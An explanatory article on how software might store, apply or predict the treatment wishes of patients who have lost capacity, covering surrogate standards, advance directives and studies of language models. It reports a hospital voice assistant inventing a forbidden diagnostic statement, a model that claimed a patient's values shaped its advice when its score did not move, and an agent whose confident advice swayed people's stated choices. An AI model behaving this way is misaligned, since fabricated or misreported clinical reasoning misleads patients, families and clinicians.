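# Representing a person's values and past wishes in automated decision systems

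## What must a system know when a person can no longer be asked?

Doctors must sometimes treat a patient who cannot tell them what treatment she wants. She may be unconscious after an accident, or too far into dementia to follow the question. Someone else then has to decide for her, and in many countries law and medical ethics direct that person to work out what she would have wanted. Since about 2007 researchers have proposed software to help with this, and a few have begun to test it. Some of it would store and apply what patients said while they still could. Other software would predict what a patient would choose, either from the choices of similar people or from material such as the patient's emails and medical records.

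*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital were unable to decide for themselves when they faced an important medical decision. Among psychiatric inpatients, the share was around 40 to 45%.

Lawyers and ethicists use "capacity" to mean the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity in a matter if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice does not show that they lack it.

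A patient can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. Utah's version of the *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* requires a patient choosing a treatment to understand its main risks and benefits, but a patient appointing somebody to choose for her need only recognise that person and roughly understand their relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* also describes some patients with locked-in syndrome who can think clearly but have no means of signalling an answer. Incapacity can be temporary, and the English Act requires whoever decides to consider whether and when the patient will regain capacity. If the decision can wait until then, nobody needs to predict what the patient would choose.

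A preference is a ranking of one option above another, whether a person states it, shows it in behaviour or leaves others to infer it. A value is something a person holds to be important and would cite as a reason for their preferences. People who share a value can still have different preferences. Of two people who both put family first, one may want every extra week with her children while the other refuses treatment so as not to burden them. A prior wish is a preference or instruction that someone expressed before losing capacity. An advance directive is a document in which a person sets out how they want to be treated if they lose capacity, and it may contain instructions, name a person to decide, or both. A surrogate is the person, usually a relative, who decides for a patient without capacity. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*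 (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), the Quinlan and Cruzan court cases helped to secure the right in the United States to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance, and a 1990 federal law required that patients be told they could write a directive.

### Two standards for deciding

A surrogate can use two main rules to decide for a patient. Substituted judgment means deciding as the patient would have, while best interests means choosing what is best for the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* traces substituted judgment to respect for autonomy and best interests to beneficence, the duty to do people good. Courts and hospitals have mostly used best interests when they knew little about the patient, so they have tended to consider what a reasonable person would want and general goods such as comfort and the return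 of lost abilities.

Suppose a man wrote in his directive that he is a fighter and that doctors must keep him alive "no matter what happens to me". He is now in pain and barely conscious, and his doctors expect him to die within weeks whatever they do. Substituted judgment favours continuing treatment, because he considered roughly this situation and said what he wanted, whereas the best-interests standard, in its general form, favours stopping life support and treating his pain.

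The usual order of the standards puts the patient's own instructions first. Where there are none, the surrogate applies substituted judgment from what is known of the patient's values and past decisions, and turns to best interests only when that information is missing or the patient never had capacity. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* instead requires everything done for a person without capacity to be in their best interests. The Act does not define that term, as its explanatory notes confirm, but it requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, any relevant written statement, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced their decision. Separate sections of the Act cover formal advance refusals of treatment. An English doctor treating the fighter therefore could not decide solely by what a reasonable person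 would want.

So information about a patient's preferences is useful under either standard, as Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* It is most useful where medicine gives no clear answer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that doctors could default to the best treatment if there were one, but many decisions depend on how the particular patient would trade length of life against its quality.

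### Ruth

Ruth is an invented patient whose case serves as an example from here on. She is 74 and on a ventilator after a severe stroke, and her doctors have found that she lacks capacity. Eight years ago she wrote "no life support if I will not recover". If treatment continues, she has a 30% chance of surviving. If she survives, she would need full-time care but could still recognise her family. Ruth once told her daughter that she admired a cousin who lived well in a wheelchair.

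The written sentence is the most direct evidence of Ruth's wishes, but it lacks details that the decision depends on. "Recover" might mean returning to her old life, living independently, or waking up and knowing her children. If she meant living independently, her doctors already know she will not recover, because she will either die or need full-time care. If she meant knowing her children, she has a 30% chance of recovering. What she meant therefore matters more than the exact odds. "Will not" is also a problem, because Ruth wrote as though somebody would know the outcome, and her doctors have only a probability.

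Different wording would have settled some of this. The optional form in the Utah Code has a box for refusing life-sustaining treatment if the person has "a medical condition from which I am not expected to recover" that prevents them from communicating with people they care about, caring for themselves, and recognising family and friends. Read literally, that box would not cover Ruth's expected condition if she survives, because she would know her family. But Ruth ticked no such box, and nobody can assume she would have chosen that limit.

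Funer and Hempeler discuss the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's argument that writing a directive is an act of deciding, and that the directive is more than evidence of what its author would choose. On that view, a doctor who sets Ruth's sentence aside overrides a decision she made. If the sentence is only evidence, the doctor may consider how old it is and weigh it against everything else known about her.

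Given the prognosis, the surrogate has to ask whether Ruth would accept a 70% chance of dying after more time on machines in exchange for a 30% chance of this particular life. The answer depends on her values, which the prognosis doesn't cover. Asking only whether she would want to live with a disability is easier, but it leaves out the risk of dying on machines and the details of the life she would have.

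Her remark about the cousin is weaker evidence, but it should not be ignored. It suggests that Ruth did not think a disabled life must be a poor one, and it counts against reading "recover" as "recover completely". English law would allow it as evidence of the beliefs and values likely to have influenced her. But she was talking about someone else, who may have kept his speech and run his own household, and people often admire in others what they would not choose for themselves. The doctors also have the remark secondhand, from a daughter who may have hopes of her own.

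A surrogate might also consider what other patients want. The review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a questionnaire survey in which most seriously ill patients would not choose treatment if it left them alive with severe functional or cognitive impairment. For a decision-maker who knew only Ruth's age and prognosis, this would be a reason to lean towards stopping treatment, but it cannot show whether Ruth shares the majority's view. A careful surrogate could consider all of these facts and still decide either to continue treatment or to stop it.

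### How well surrogates predict

Researchers usually test surrogates on patients who can still answer. They describe a hypothetical illness, ask the patient which treatment she would want, separately ask the surrogate what the patient would say, and count the matches. In *Substituted judgment*, Seckler and colleagues (1991) asked elderly, chronically ill patients whether they would want resuscitation, first in their current health and then with progressive dementia. They compared the patients' decisions with the views of their close relatives and doctors.

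*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' preferences 68% of the time, the figure most later papers rely on. It reviewed 16 studies, found through PubMed, the Cochrane Library and the reference lists of papers, which covered 151 hypothetical scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patient and surrogate, and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes. This gives Ruth's daughter reason to doubt how well she knows her mother's mind, which she might reasonably have thought was her main qualification.

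Some papers go further and describe surrogates as no better than chance. Whether that is fair depends on how often guesses would match patients' answers. If patients split evenly between two options, a coin flip would match them half the time. 68% is far above that, and the margin of error would be only about two percentage points even if each patient-surrogate pair's answers counted as a single observation. But patients often do not split evenly. Suppose that 80% of patients want some treatment, and that surrogates also answer "yes" 80% of the time but have no idea which patients want it. They would agree on "yes" in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and on "no" in another 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would match patients 68% of the time by chance, and surrogates who always answered "yes" would match them 80% of the time.

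Real preferences can be lopsided in this way. *Older patients and intensive care*, a survey published in 2026, found that 74.4% of older patients would have accepted admission to intensive care and 46.6% would have accepted artificial nutrition. Someone who answered "yes" for every patient would look like a good judge of the intensive care question and a poor judge of the nutrition question, while knowing nothing about any of them. So the review supports the statement that surrogates are wrong about a third of the time, but not the blanket statement that they are guessing. A pooled percentage cannot show how much of their success comes from knowing the patient. The same caution applies to any percentage that the maker of a prediction system reports.

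The review is also limited by its benchmark, which is what people say about an imagined illness. They may choose differently in a real one. Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about what a person would have chosen.

### Why surrogates err

Surrogates' treatment decisions partly reflect their own preferences. *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, an experiment by Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, found that when a patient's wishes were unclear, respondents tended to choose treatments that matched their own preferences. Nicholas later led a larger study, published in *JAMA Network Open* on 7 October 2026. As Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports, nearly 6,000 people read two short cases about an 85-year-old who was unconscious in hospital with a sudden, severe illness.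 The patient had dementia in only one of the cases, and the researchers randomly varied details such as the treatment and the advance directive. Respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient.

HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) gives the share of cases in which respondents recommended that the surrogate choose life-sustaining treatment:

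| Patient's advance directive | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Requests comfort care only | 7.6% | 14.4% |

The middle row is the striking one. These respondents did not have to predict anything, because the directive requested treatment, and yet most of them recommended against it when the patient had dementia. A third did so even when the patient did not. Some of what looks like failure to know a patient's wishes may be unwillingness to follow them. (The gap between the two figures in that row is 25.3 points. Psychiatric News gives 18.6 points for the same comparison, which is closer to the overall difference between patients with and without dementia.)

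This is evidence about attitudes and cannot show how accurate surrogates are. The patients were fictional, and although about 2,000 of the respondents cared for an adult, none was deciding for a relative in intensive care. The cases also left out the chance of survival and the severity of the dementia, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about both. The researchers advise patients to choose a surrogate who shares their values and to discuss their goals regularly and explicitly. The advice about values follows fairly naturally from the results. The advice about discussion is harder to reconcile with the 2006 review, which found no gain from it, unless regular and explicit conversations work better than those in the earlier studies.

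Surrogates who understand the patient's values can also misjudge the prognosis. MDedge's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill* describes research by Zier and colleagues, who found that surrogates tended to interpret doctors' prognoses optimistically. Surrogates who simply distrusted the forecasts would have erred in both directions. If Ruth's daughter hears "30%" and thinks the chance is closer to 60%, she could represent her mother's values perfectly and still make a choice her mother would have rejected.

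Sometimes a person has formed few wishes for a system to know. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 35.7% of the patients had never thought about life-sustaining measures, and 73.1% would rather leave the decision to someone else, naming doctors and relatives equally often. Some of them may care more about who decides than about what that person chooses. Shalowitz and colleagues allowed for this possibility when they called for research into whether surrogates benefit patients and families in ways that do not depend on accuracy.

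### Three questions

Suppose Ruth's daughter concludes that her mother would have wanted the ventilator switched off. She may be wrong about what her mother would have wanted. Even if she is right, she may still wonder whether a sentence written eight years ago, or a sound guess about what Ruth would say today, should settle what happens now. Better evidence about Ruth will not answer that question, because it is about authority. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* makes the same distinction within substituted judgment, which combines a counterfactual question (what would the patient have decided?) with a normative claim (others should do what the patient would have decided).

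If software is used, somebody must also put Ruth's sentence, her remark about the cousin and her doctors' forecast into a form that a computer can process. That person must either give "recover" one meaning or find a way to keep several open. A programmer who chose "recover completely" would have largely decided Ruth's case before anyone had asked about her.

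## How do systems apply wishes a person has stated?

Applying a stated wish takes several steps. Somebody asks the person what she wants and records the answer. When she loses capacity, perhaps years later, the hospital has to find the record, pick out the instruction and decide whether she is now in the circumstances she had in mind. Only then can a person or a program turn the wish into a recommendation. Most software researchers have built so far handles one or two of these steps. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to repair because, by the time they matter, the person can no longer correct them.

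Most of the steps in applying Ruth's sentence, "no life support if I will not recover", are easy once the hospital has found it. Ruth refused a treatment, and a ventilator is plainly a form of life support, so a simple program could match her instruction to the decision her doctors face. The harder step is deciding whether "I will not recover" is true of her now, which someone must do before anyone can act on the refusal.

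### Asking and recording

A word like "recover" is easiest to clarify while the person who wrote it can still explain it. Doctors call this kind of talk a serious illness conversation, and it often happens late or not at all. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 37% of seriously ill older adults reported having had one with a doctor. The conversations that did happen took place an average of 33 days before death.

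Rahman and colleagues tried using a voice assistant, ED GOAL-AI, to interview older patients in a hospital emergency department about their future care. It runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which the researchers trained further on 500 synthetic conversations based on transcripts of real ones. The assistant asks what a good day looks like for the patient, what she understands about her medical problems and what matters most to her in future care. It then asks whether she has discussed with the people closest to her what care she would accept if she got sicker, and what would be most important to her if she had little time left. It can ask up to two follow-up questions when an answer is brief or ambiguous. Its instructions forbid it to offer a diagnosis, a prognosis or treatment advice.

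Of the 55 patients in the pilot, 49 completed the conversation, which took 4.5 minutes on average, and 46 found the assistant acceptable. Four of the six unfinished conversations failed for technical reasons. In one of them the assistant made up a diagnostic statement, which its instructions prohibited. The researchers traced the faults to how the software kept track of the conversation and saw no more after fixing it. They also noticed that when seriously ill patients became tearful, the assistant sometimes replied "I completely understand", a phrase clinicians learn to avoid.

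Patients rated how well they felt heard at 4.25 out of 5 for the assistant and 4.49 for their doctors, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that patients felt equally heard by both, because the study had no group of patients who went through the same questions with a doctor, and a sample of 55 could easily miss a real difference.

These figures don't measure the quality of the wishes the conversation produced. "Completed" means that the patient reached the end of the questions, and the ratings cover respect, clarity and ease. Rahman and colleagues did not test whether a doctor reading the record would know what to do, whether two doctors would read it the same way, or whether the patient would still endorse it a week later. None of the five questions names a treatment. The closest asks only whether the patient has discussed what care she would accept,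 so "yes" is a full answer. A patient could say that a good day is one with her grandchildren and feel heard, yet nobody would know whether she would accept a ventilator for a 30% chance of more such days.

The researchers designed the pilot to find out whether patients would tolerate such a conversation, and it suggests that most will. A record of someone's values can also help in situations that a list of treatments doesn't cover. But the assistant might not have caught the problem in Ruth's sentence. "Recover" is an ordinary word, and a chatbot or a tired doctor might not think to ask what it meant.

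Medical records can also fail to reflect the wishes a patient has stated. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study at several hospitals in which patients' stated preferences agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. A system that followed such records accurately would reproduce their errors.

### Finding a directive, if there is one

Most people have not written a directive. In a September 2025 survey of 8,750 people, Pew Research Center found that 31% of U.S. adults had made a living will or other advance directive (*Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences*, 2025). The share seems to have changed little. HealthExec's *Two-thirds of patients haven't completed advance directives for end-of-life care* describes a 2017 review of more than 795,000 people, of whom 29.3% had a living will. In that review,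 people with a chronic illness were only slightly more likely than healthy adults to have some form of directive (38.2% compared with 32.7%).

Advance directives are less common in some other countries. *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults*, published in 2026, found that 11.1% of older people had one. The share ranged from 7.7% of those without formal education to 20.9% of those who had been to college. So a system that can only apply written wishes would have no directive to use for most patients, and would serve educated patients better than others. This is a major reason for trying to predict wishes from other data.

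Clinicians may not have access to a directive even when one exists. In *End-of-life situations in cardiology*, a qualitative study of staff at a large university hospital, one doctor said that directives are hard to learn of when the patient arrives through the emergency services and there is no complete registry. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) note in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* that clinicians often cannot open forms that a patient completed elsewhere, and that many people do not know they can update theirs. Relatives who know a person's wishes can also fail to pass them on. One man in the same study recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that he told the doctor the wrong thing in the panic of her last hours.

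Ordinary software could do much to solve the problems of storing and retrieving directives, without a language model. But a registry would not make the documents clearer. The cardiology doctor who complained about finding directives also called them "often really vague" and said that after reading one "you still don't know what the patient really wants". *Variables that influence the medical decision regarding Advance Directives*, a narrative review, likewise found that most directives do not specify which treatments the patient would allow.

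Age adds to the difficulty. Ruth wrote her sentence eight years ago, and two participants in the study by Sim and colleagues observed that medicine moves quickly enough to make today's "terminal" prognosis wrong within months or years. Someone who refused a treatment because of what it used to involve may have had no objection to its current form. (She may also have changed her mind, which is a separate problem.)

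### Does the condition hold?

Most directives are conditional. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments in advance decisions* explains that people state what they would want in hypothetical situations, and the directive guides their care if one of those situations arises. In Germany directives are legally binding, but the treating doctor first judges whether the patient's condition matches the one in the document. In *Attending Icu Physicians And Residents Do Not Agree*, Leder, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2015) call the phrase that states this condition the "applicability statement" and give "in the event of a terminal illness" as a common example. They report that senior intensive care doctors and doctors still in training disagreed about whether directives applied.

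*Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* shows how much can depend on judging whether a directive's conditions are met. The study covered 477 patients who died in intensive care at a German university hospital in 2010 and 2011. About 62 of them (13%) had a directive. Doctors took half of these directives into account and set the rest aside because they judged that the patient's state of health did not meet the stated conditions. Researchers who later reviewed the medical records concluded that 89% of the patients with directives had met them. By that count, doctors would have set aside roughly two dozen directives that applied.

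The true number may be smaller, because the researchers reviewed patients who had all died, and "if I am dying" is much easier to confirm afterwards than on the third day in intensive care. Hindsight could therefore explain some of the gap between 50% and 89%. Even so, a gap that large suggests that deciding whether a directive's conditions are met takes judgment.

Doctors' own inclinations probably matter too. According to *Variables that influence the medical decision regarding Advance Directives*, most doctors will not follow a directive if treatment could reverse the patient's condition. The review also cites research in which doctors' agreement with directives was 99% for resuscitation, 80% for mechanical ventilation and 78% for artificial nutrition. A doctor who gives Ruth a 30% chance of survival may see her stroke as survivable and treat her sentence as not yet relevant.

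Fully informing patients before they write directives may not make doctors' decisions more consistent. In *Impact of Advance Directives on the decision-making in Intensive Care Unit*, Smirdec, Pereira and Lautrette (2019) gave eight patients full information by video and in an interview with an intensive care doctor, then asked them to write directives. Doctors from 28 French intensive care units made decisions about these patients in simulated scenarios, first without the directives and then with them. The analysis used complete data from 102 doctors. *Impact of advance directives on the variability between intensivists*, the fuller account of the study, reports that doctors chose to forgo life-sustaining treatment more often when they had the directives, but disagreed with one another as much as before.

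The wording of the directives may explain this. The patients wrote in articulate, well-structured sentences about their relatives, treatment they saw as excessive, and their fear of pain and of losing their autonomy, but never used the word "death". Smirdec and colleagues concluded that the directives expressed wishes for the end of life rather than formal guidelines on medical care. Explaining the medicine to patients evidently did not make them write like doctors, and it may be unreasonable to expect it to.

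The same question arises if a program stores Ruth's sentence as a rule that refuses life support once "will not recover" is true. Even if somebody settles that recovering means knowing her children, the rule still needs a threshold for how sure the doctors must be, which Ruth didn't give. If there is a 70% chance that she will not recover, the program would refuse life support with a threshold of 50% but not with one of 90%.

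A language model given the sentence and Ruth's medical notes would probably still produce an answer, but it would rest on one meaning and one threshold that nobody had knowingly chosen. It would be more useful for the model to list the possible meanings and what follows from each, so that Ruth's daughter could look for anything Ruth had said about what recovering meant to her.

### From a wish to a recommendation

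*Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations*, a proof of concept published in *Critical Care Explorations* in August 2024, was an early test of language models on this kind of decision. Nolan, Balch and colleagues wrote scenarios for 50 imaginary patients who lacked decision-making capacity and needed an urgent decision. For each patient, they wrote five profiles of values, in formats ranging from numerical rankings to short narratives. The models had to identify the treatment under consideration and recommend what to do given the profile.

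The models correctly identified the treatment the doctors were deciding on in 44 of the 50 scenarios, but this is easier to find in a text than what the patient would have wanted. Three experts then rated the recommendations, which averaged 3.92 out of 5 for being medically plausible and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. The second rating matters most here, and its average could come from recommendations that were all fairly good or from a mixture of excellent and bad ones. Because the patients were imaginary, nobody could ask them whether the experts had judged the fit correctly.

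Scores were highest when the values came as short, free-text narratives, probably because a narrative, unlike a ranking, can give the reasons behind a preference. Free text also makes the systems harder to check, since the French doctors interpreted it in very different ways.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026), a preprint from March 2026, tests whether a patient's stated values change what a model recommends. Basu took two cases from the notes of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and the other had chest discomfort. Basu wrote 13 versions of each case. Twelve each added a different statement, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", and one noted that the patient had stated no preference. Four language models made a recommendation for each version, which gave 104 trials, and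 scored how aggressive their recommendation was from 1 (most conservative) to 5.

| Model | Average score with no stated preference | Average shift after a statement, in points | Statements that moved the score in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

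The average shifts were 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum. (The text of the preprint gives 3% to 7%, but its index and tables support the higher figures.) GPT-5.2's default score was 1.5 points above Claude's, a bigger difference than any model's average shift. If the scores are comparable across models, which they may not be, a patient's treatment could depend more on which model her hospital bought than on her stated values.

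Basu's method makes the models look somewhat less responsive than they were. A model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point, so it cannot shift by the four-point maximum. The averages also include four statements, such as a request to hear all the options, that Basu did not expect to make treatment more or less aggressive. On the statements about risk and about quality versus length of life, the average shift was a little over one point. It is also unclear how far the scores should have moved, since someone with chest discomfort may need much the same tests whatever she values. The models rated their own advice on a scale that nobody has validated, and Basu used two cases and ran each trial once.

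Most of these objections do not affect the finding about acknowledgement. Basu's instructions told the models to take stated preferences into account, and the answer form had a box for whether they had acknowledged the patient's values. The models marked this box "true" in every usable answer to a case with a stated preference. Gemini's answers also always indicated that the patient's values had influenced the recommendation, yet its score did not change when the patient put quality of life first. The wording of its advice may have changed, but a doctor could not have learned from the box whether it had. A better check is to give the model the opposite value and see whether its recommendation changes.

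Basu tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions on the chest discomfort case to make the model pay more attention to the patient's values, but none clearly helped. When the model had to list those values before making a recommendation, its average shift was slightly smaller. When it had to score each treatment option against several criteria, it moved in the expected direction for five of the eight statements, up from four. None of the changes in score was statistically significant.

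Doctors, too, can discuss a patient's values without applying them. The Hospitalist summarises a study of 249 recorded meetings between intensive care staff and the families of patients without capacity. The patient's values or preferences came up in 68.4% of the meetings, but in 55.7% nobody deliberated about how to apply them to the decision. According to the American Medical Association's article *Many ICU talks with family fall short on shared decision-making*, clinicians based a recommendation explicitly on the patient's values in only about 8% of deliberations. Models that mention a value but barely use it are therefore not obviously worse than current practice. However, they may be harder to correct, because relatives can notice when a doctor never mentions the patient's wishes, whereas a model's answer will nearly always mention them.

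### Letting people check the answers in advance

People who still have decision-making capacity can say whether a system has applied their wishes correctly. In a December 2025 study by Sim and colleagues, 15 people aged 40 or over in Singapore tried out an AI agent that might one day speak for them. They told the agent, which ran on the language model GPT-4o, what activities and goals mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. In each of five scenarios, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, and only then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons. Their feedback went into the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

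Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then changed their mind. The agent's recommendation matched the participant's original choice in the other 56 cases, or about 75% of the total.

Based on the decisions that Sim and colleagues list, someone who knew nothing about the participants would have matched 53 of the 75 choices by answering "yes" in the two scenarios with the better prognosis and "no" in the other three. The agent, which had each person's goals, trade-offs and feedback to draw on, matched only three more. With 15 participants, that difference is too small to show that the agent was using what people had told it about themselves.

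The nine changes of mind could have different explanations. Some participants may have reconsidered and found that the agent's reasoning fitted their values better than their first answer. One said that it gave her words for what she was feeling. Others may have deferred to confidently worded text. A hospital that used such an agent to record wishes would do well to keep both the person's first answer and the revised one, because otherwise nobody could later tell how much of the wish had come from the software.

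Several participants also disliked having to answer yes or no. One said he was thinking "yes, maybe with some condition". Another wanted the agent to describe how much she would suffer and what her chances were. She would accept resuscitation if she could assume she would return to normal, and refuse it if she would end up on a tube in intensive care until she died. A form with a single box for resuscitation would have recorded her answer as yes or no, depending on which outcome she had in mind.

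## How do systems infer wishes a person never stated?

Most patients leave no directive, and those who write one often fail to foresee the decision their doctors later face. In these cases, a system has to infer what the patient would choose. A patient preference predictor (PPP) does this from the recorded preferences of people who resemble her. A personalised patient preference predictor (P4) uses material about the patient herself, such as her emails and earlier treatment decisions. Both can only estimate how likely she would be to choose one option over another.

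### Turning scores into probabilities

Many prediction models start by giving each option a score, written U for utility. A higher score means that the model expects the person to want that option more. The model then takes the difference between two scores and converts it into a probability with the logistic function:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

P(A over B) is the probability that the person would choose A rather than B, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If A and B have equal scores, the probability of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and to 88% if A scores two points higher. The probability gets closer to 100% as the lead grows but never reaches it.

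Suppose a model had to predict whether Ruth would choose to stay on the ventilator, and stopping scored 0. The score for continuing could be her chance of survival, 0.3, multiplied by the value she would place on the life that followed, minus the burden of more time on machines. If she valued that life at 5 and the burden counted for 1, continuing would score 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5, and the probability that she would choose it would be 62%. If she valued that life at only 2, the score would be −0.4 and the probability 40%. The doctors' forecast is the same in both cases, but the prediction also depends on something nobody has measured, the value she would place on a life in which she needs full-time care but knows her family.

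A mistaken forecast also changes the answer. With the value at 5, someone who believed Ruth had a 60% chance of survival would score continuing at 2, and the probability would rise to 88%.

These numbers are invented. To get real ones, researchers ask people to choose between many pairs of options, then find the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. If someone repeatedly gives up months of life to avoid disability, her weight on disability will be large. The ratio between two weights is the rate at which she trades one thing for the other. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) applies the version of this method for several options to language models' choices, and uses the weights to calculate how much the models would implicitly pay for a feature. Developers also use the logistic function to train language models. *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic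 into Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to train a medical chatbot on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. A response's score depends on how much more probable training has made it, and training widens the gap between the two scores in favour of the chosen response.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to both options leaves it unchanged, so the formula cannot distinguish a patient who finds both options tolerable from one who finds both dreadful. Doubling every score changes the prediction, in Ruth's case from 62% to 73%. The size of the scores therefore reflects how consistently people choose as well as how much they care. If someone is torn between two treatments or answers the survey carelessly, the fitted scores will be close together.

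The formula also shows why even a good model makes mistakes. If the probability that Ruth would choose to stop is 73%, the best guess is "stop", and that guess has a 27% chance of being wrong. More information about her could lower that chance, but some of it may come from real indecision, which no data would remove.

### Predicting from people like the patient

The patient preference predictor (PPP) goes back to 2007, when Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler discussed using population data to decide for patients without capacity. As Funer and Hempeler recount, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed it in 2014, relying on evidence that treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, education, occupation, religion and where a person lives.

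Rid and Wendler suggested collecting the data through large surveys. Respondents would report these characteristics along with their physical and psychological condition, their general attitudes and values, and any relevant experience. They would then say which treatments they would want in a range of hypothetical illnesses. A statistical model would learn how the answers vary with the characteristics. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter what they knew about her, and the model would estimate the probability that she would want a given treatment. Rid and Wendler thought such a model could predict the preferences of an average person at least as well as surrogates do.

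No survey would contain many people who match Ruth exactly, since eight characteristics with only three categories each produce 6,561 combinations. A simple model avoids this problem by estimating one weight for each characteristic and adding the weights. This assumes that being religious, for instance, shifts the score by the same amount at 45 as at 85, unless the researchers build in an exception. The survey must also have asked about a situation like hers, and few surveys would ask about a stroke that leaves a 30% chance of surviving into full-time care.

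The model's accuracy also has a limit that a bigger survey cannot remove. Suppose the model puts Ruth in a group of 100 women with the same characteristics, 60 of whom would refuse the ventilator. Its best option is to predict refusal for all 100, which will be right for 60 of them. Surveying more people would only make the 60% estimate more precise. To predict more accurately, the model needs information that separates the 60 women from the other 40.

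This is why researchers have looked for more personal data. Funer and Hempeler describe an "autonomy algorithm" proposed by Lamanna and Byrne, which would use health records and social media activity, including posts a patient had "liked", to estimate how likely she was to consent to a treatment. *Patient preference predictors revisited* calls the resulting competition a "race for Px", in which each new predictor is more personal than the last. The competitors hypothesize that more detailed data and artificial intelligence will bring predictions closer to what patients want.

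### A test on Swiss survey data

The PPP remained untested for a decade. Starke and colleagues (2025) then built a proof of concept, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*), using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. They trained three models to predict whether a participant would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. A simple model used demographic data, a clinical model used information that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and a personalised model added richer information about the individual's preferences.

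The researchers used fivefold cross-validation so that a model could not score well just by memorising answers. They divided the participants into five parts, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did.

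As with the 68% for surrogates, how impressive 70.6% is depends on how lopsided the participants' answers were. Two other analyses of the Swiss survey give a rough estimate of the share who wanted resuscitation. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* reports 65.2% of 1,469 respondents, and *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* reports 58.6% of 1,430. Starke and colleagues may have used a different group of respondents. But if the share in their sample was in this range, answering "yes" for everybody would have been right about 59% to 65% of the time, and the best model would have done 5 to 12 percentage points better.

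That range also means the personal information can have added no more than about 12 points, even if the personalised model was the most accurate and the demographic model did no better than answering "yes" every time. If the partners were right less than 59% of the time, always answering "yes" would probably have beaten them too, so a model could have done so without learning much about anyone.

The survey answers have another weakness as training data. Only 9.3% of respondents in *Overestimation of Survival Rates* knew that a 70-year-old resuscitated outside hospital in Switzerland has at most a 25% chance of surviving until discharge. Those who knew this were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after the researchers adjusted for social, regional and health differences. A model trained on everyone's answers would therefore mostly learn what people want when they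 misjudge the odds, even though it could predict those answers very accurately. Telling respondents the survival rate before asking for their preference would produce more useful data.

Answers to other questions are much easier to predict. In *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, 92.2% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they faced a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. A hospital could not be sure that this figure applies to Ruth, because "permanent mental incapacity" is nearly as ambiguous as her word "recover", and respondents may not have applied the term to someone who still recognises her family.

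### Training a model on one person

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed the P4, which would predict a patient's preferences from the patient's own material. They would fine-tune a large language model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of texts, such as the patient's emails, blog posts, social media, health records and earlier treatment decisions. Patients could also answer questions about hypothetical illnesses during routine care, or take part in choice experiments designed to bring out their values. Patients could say which sources the system should use and how much each should count.

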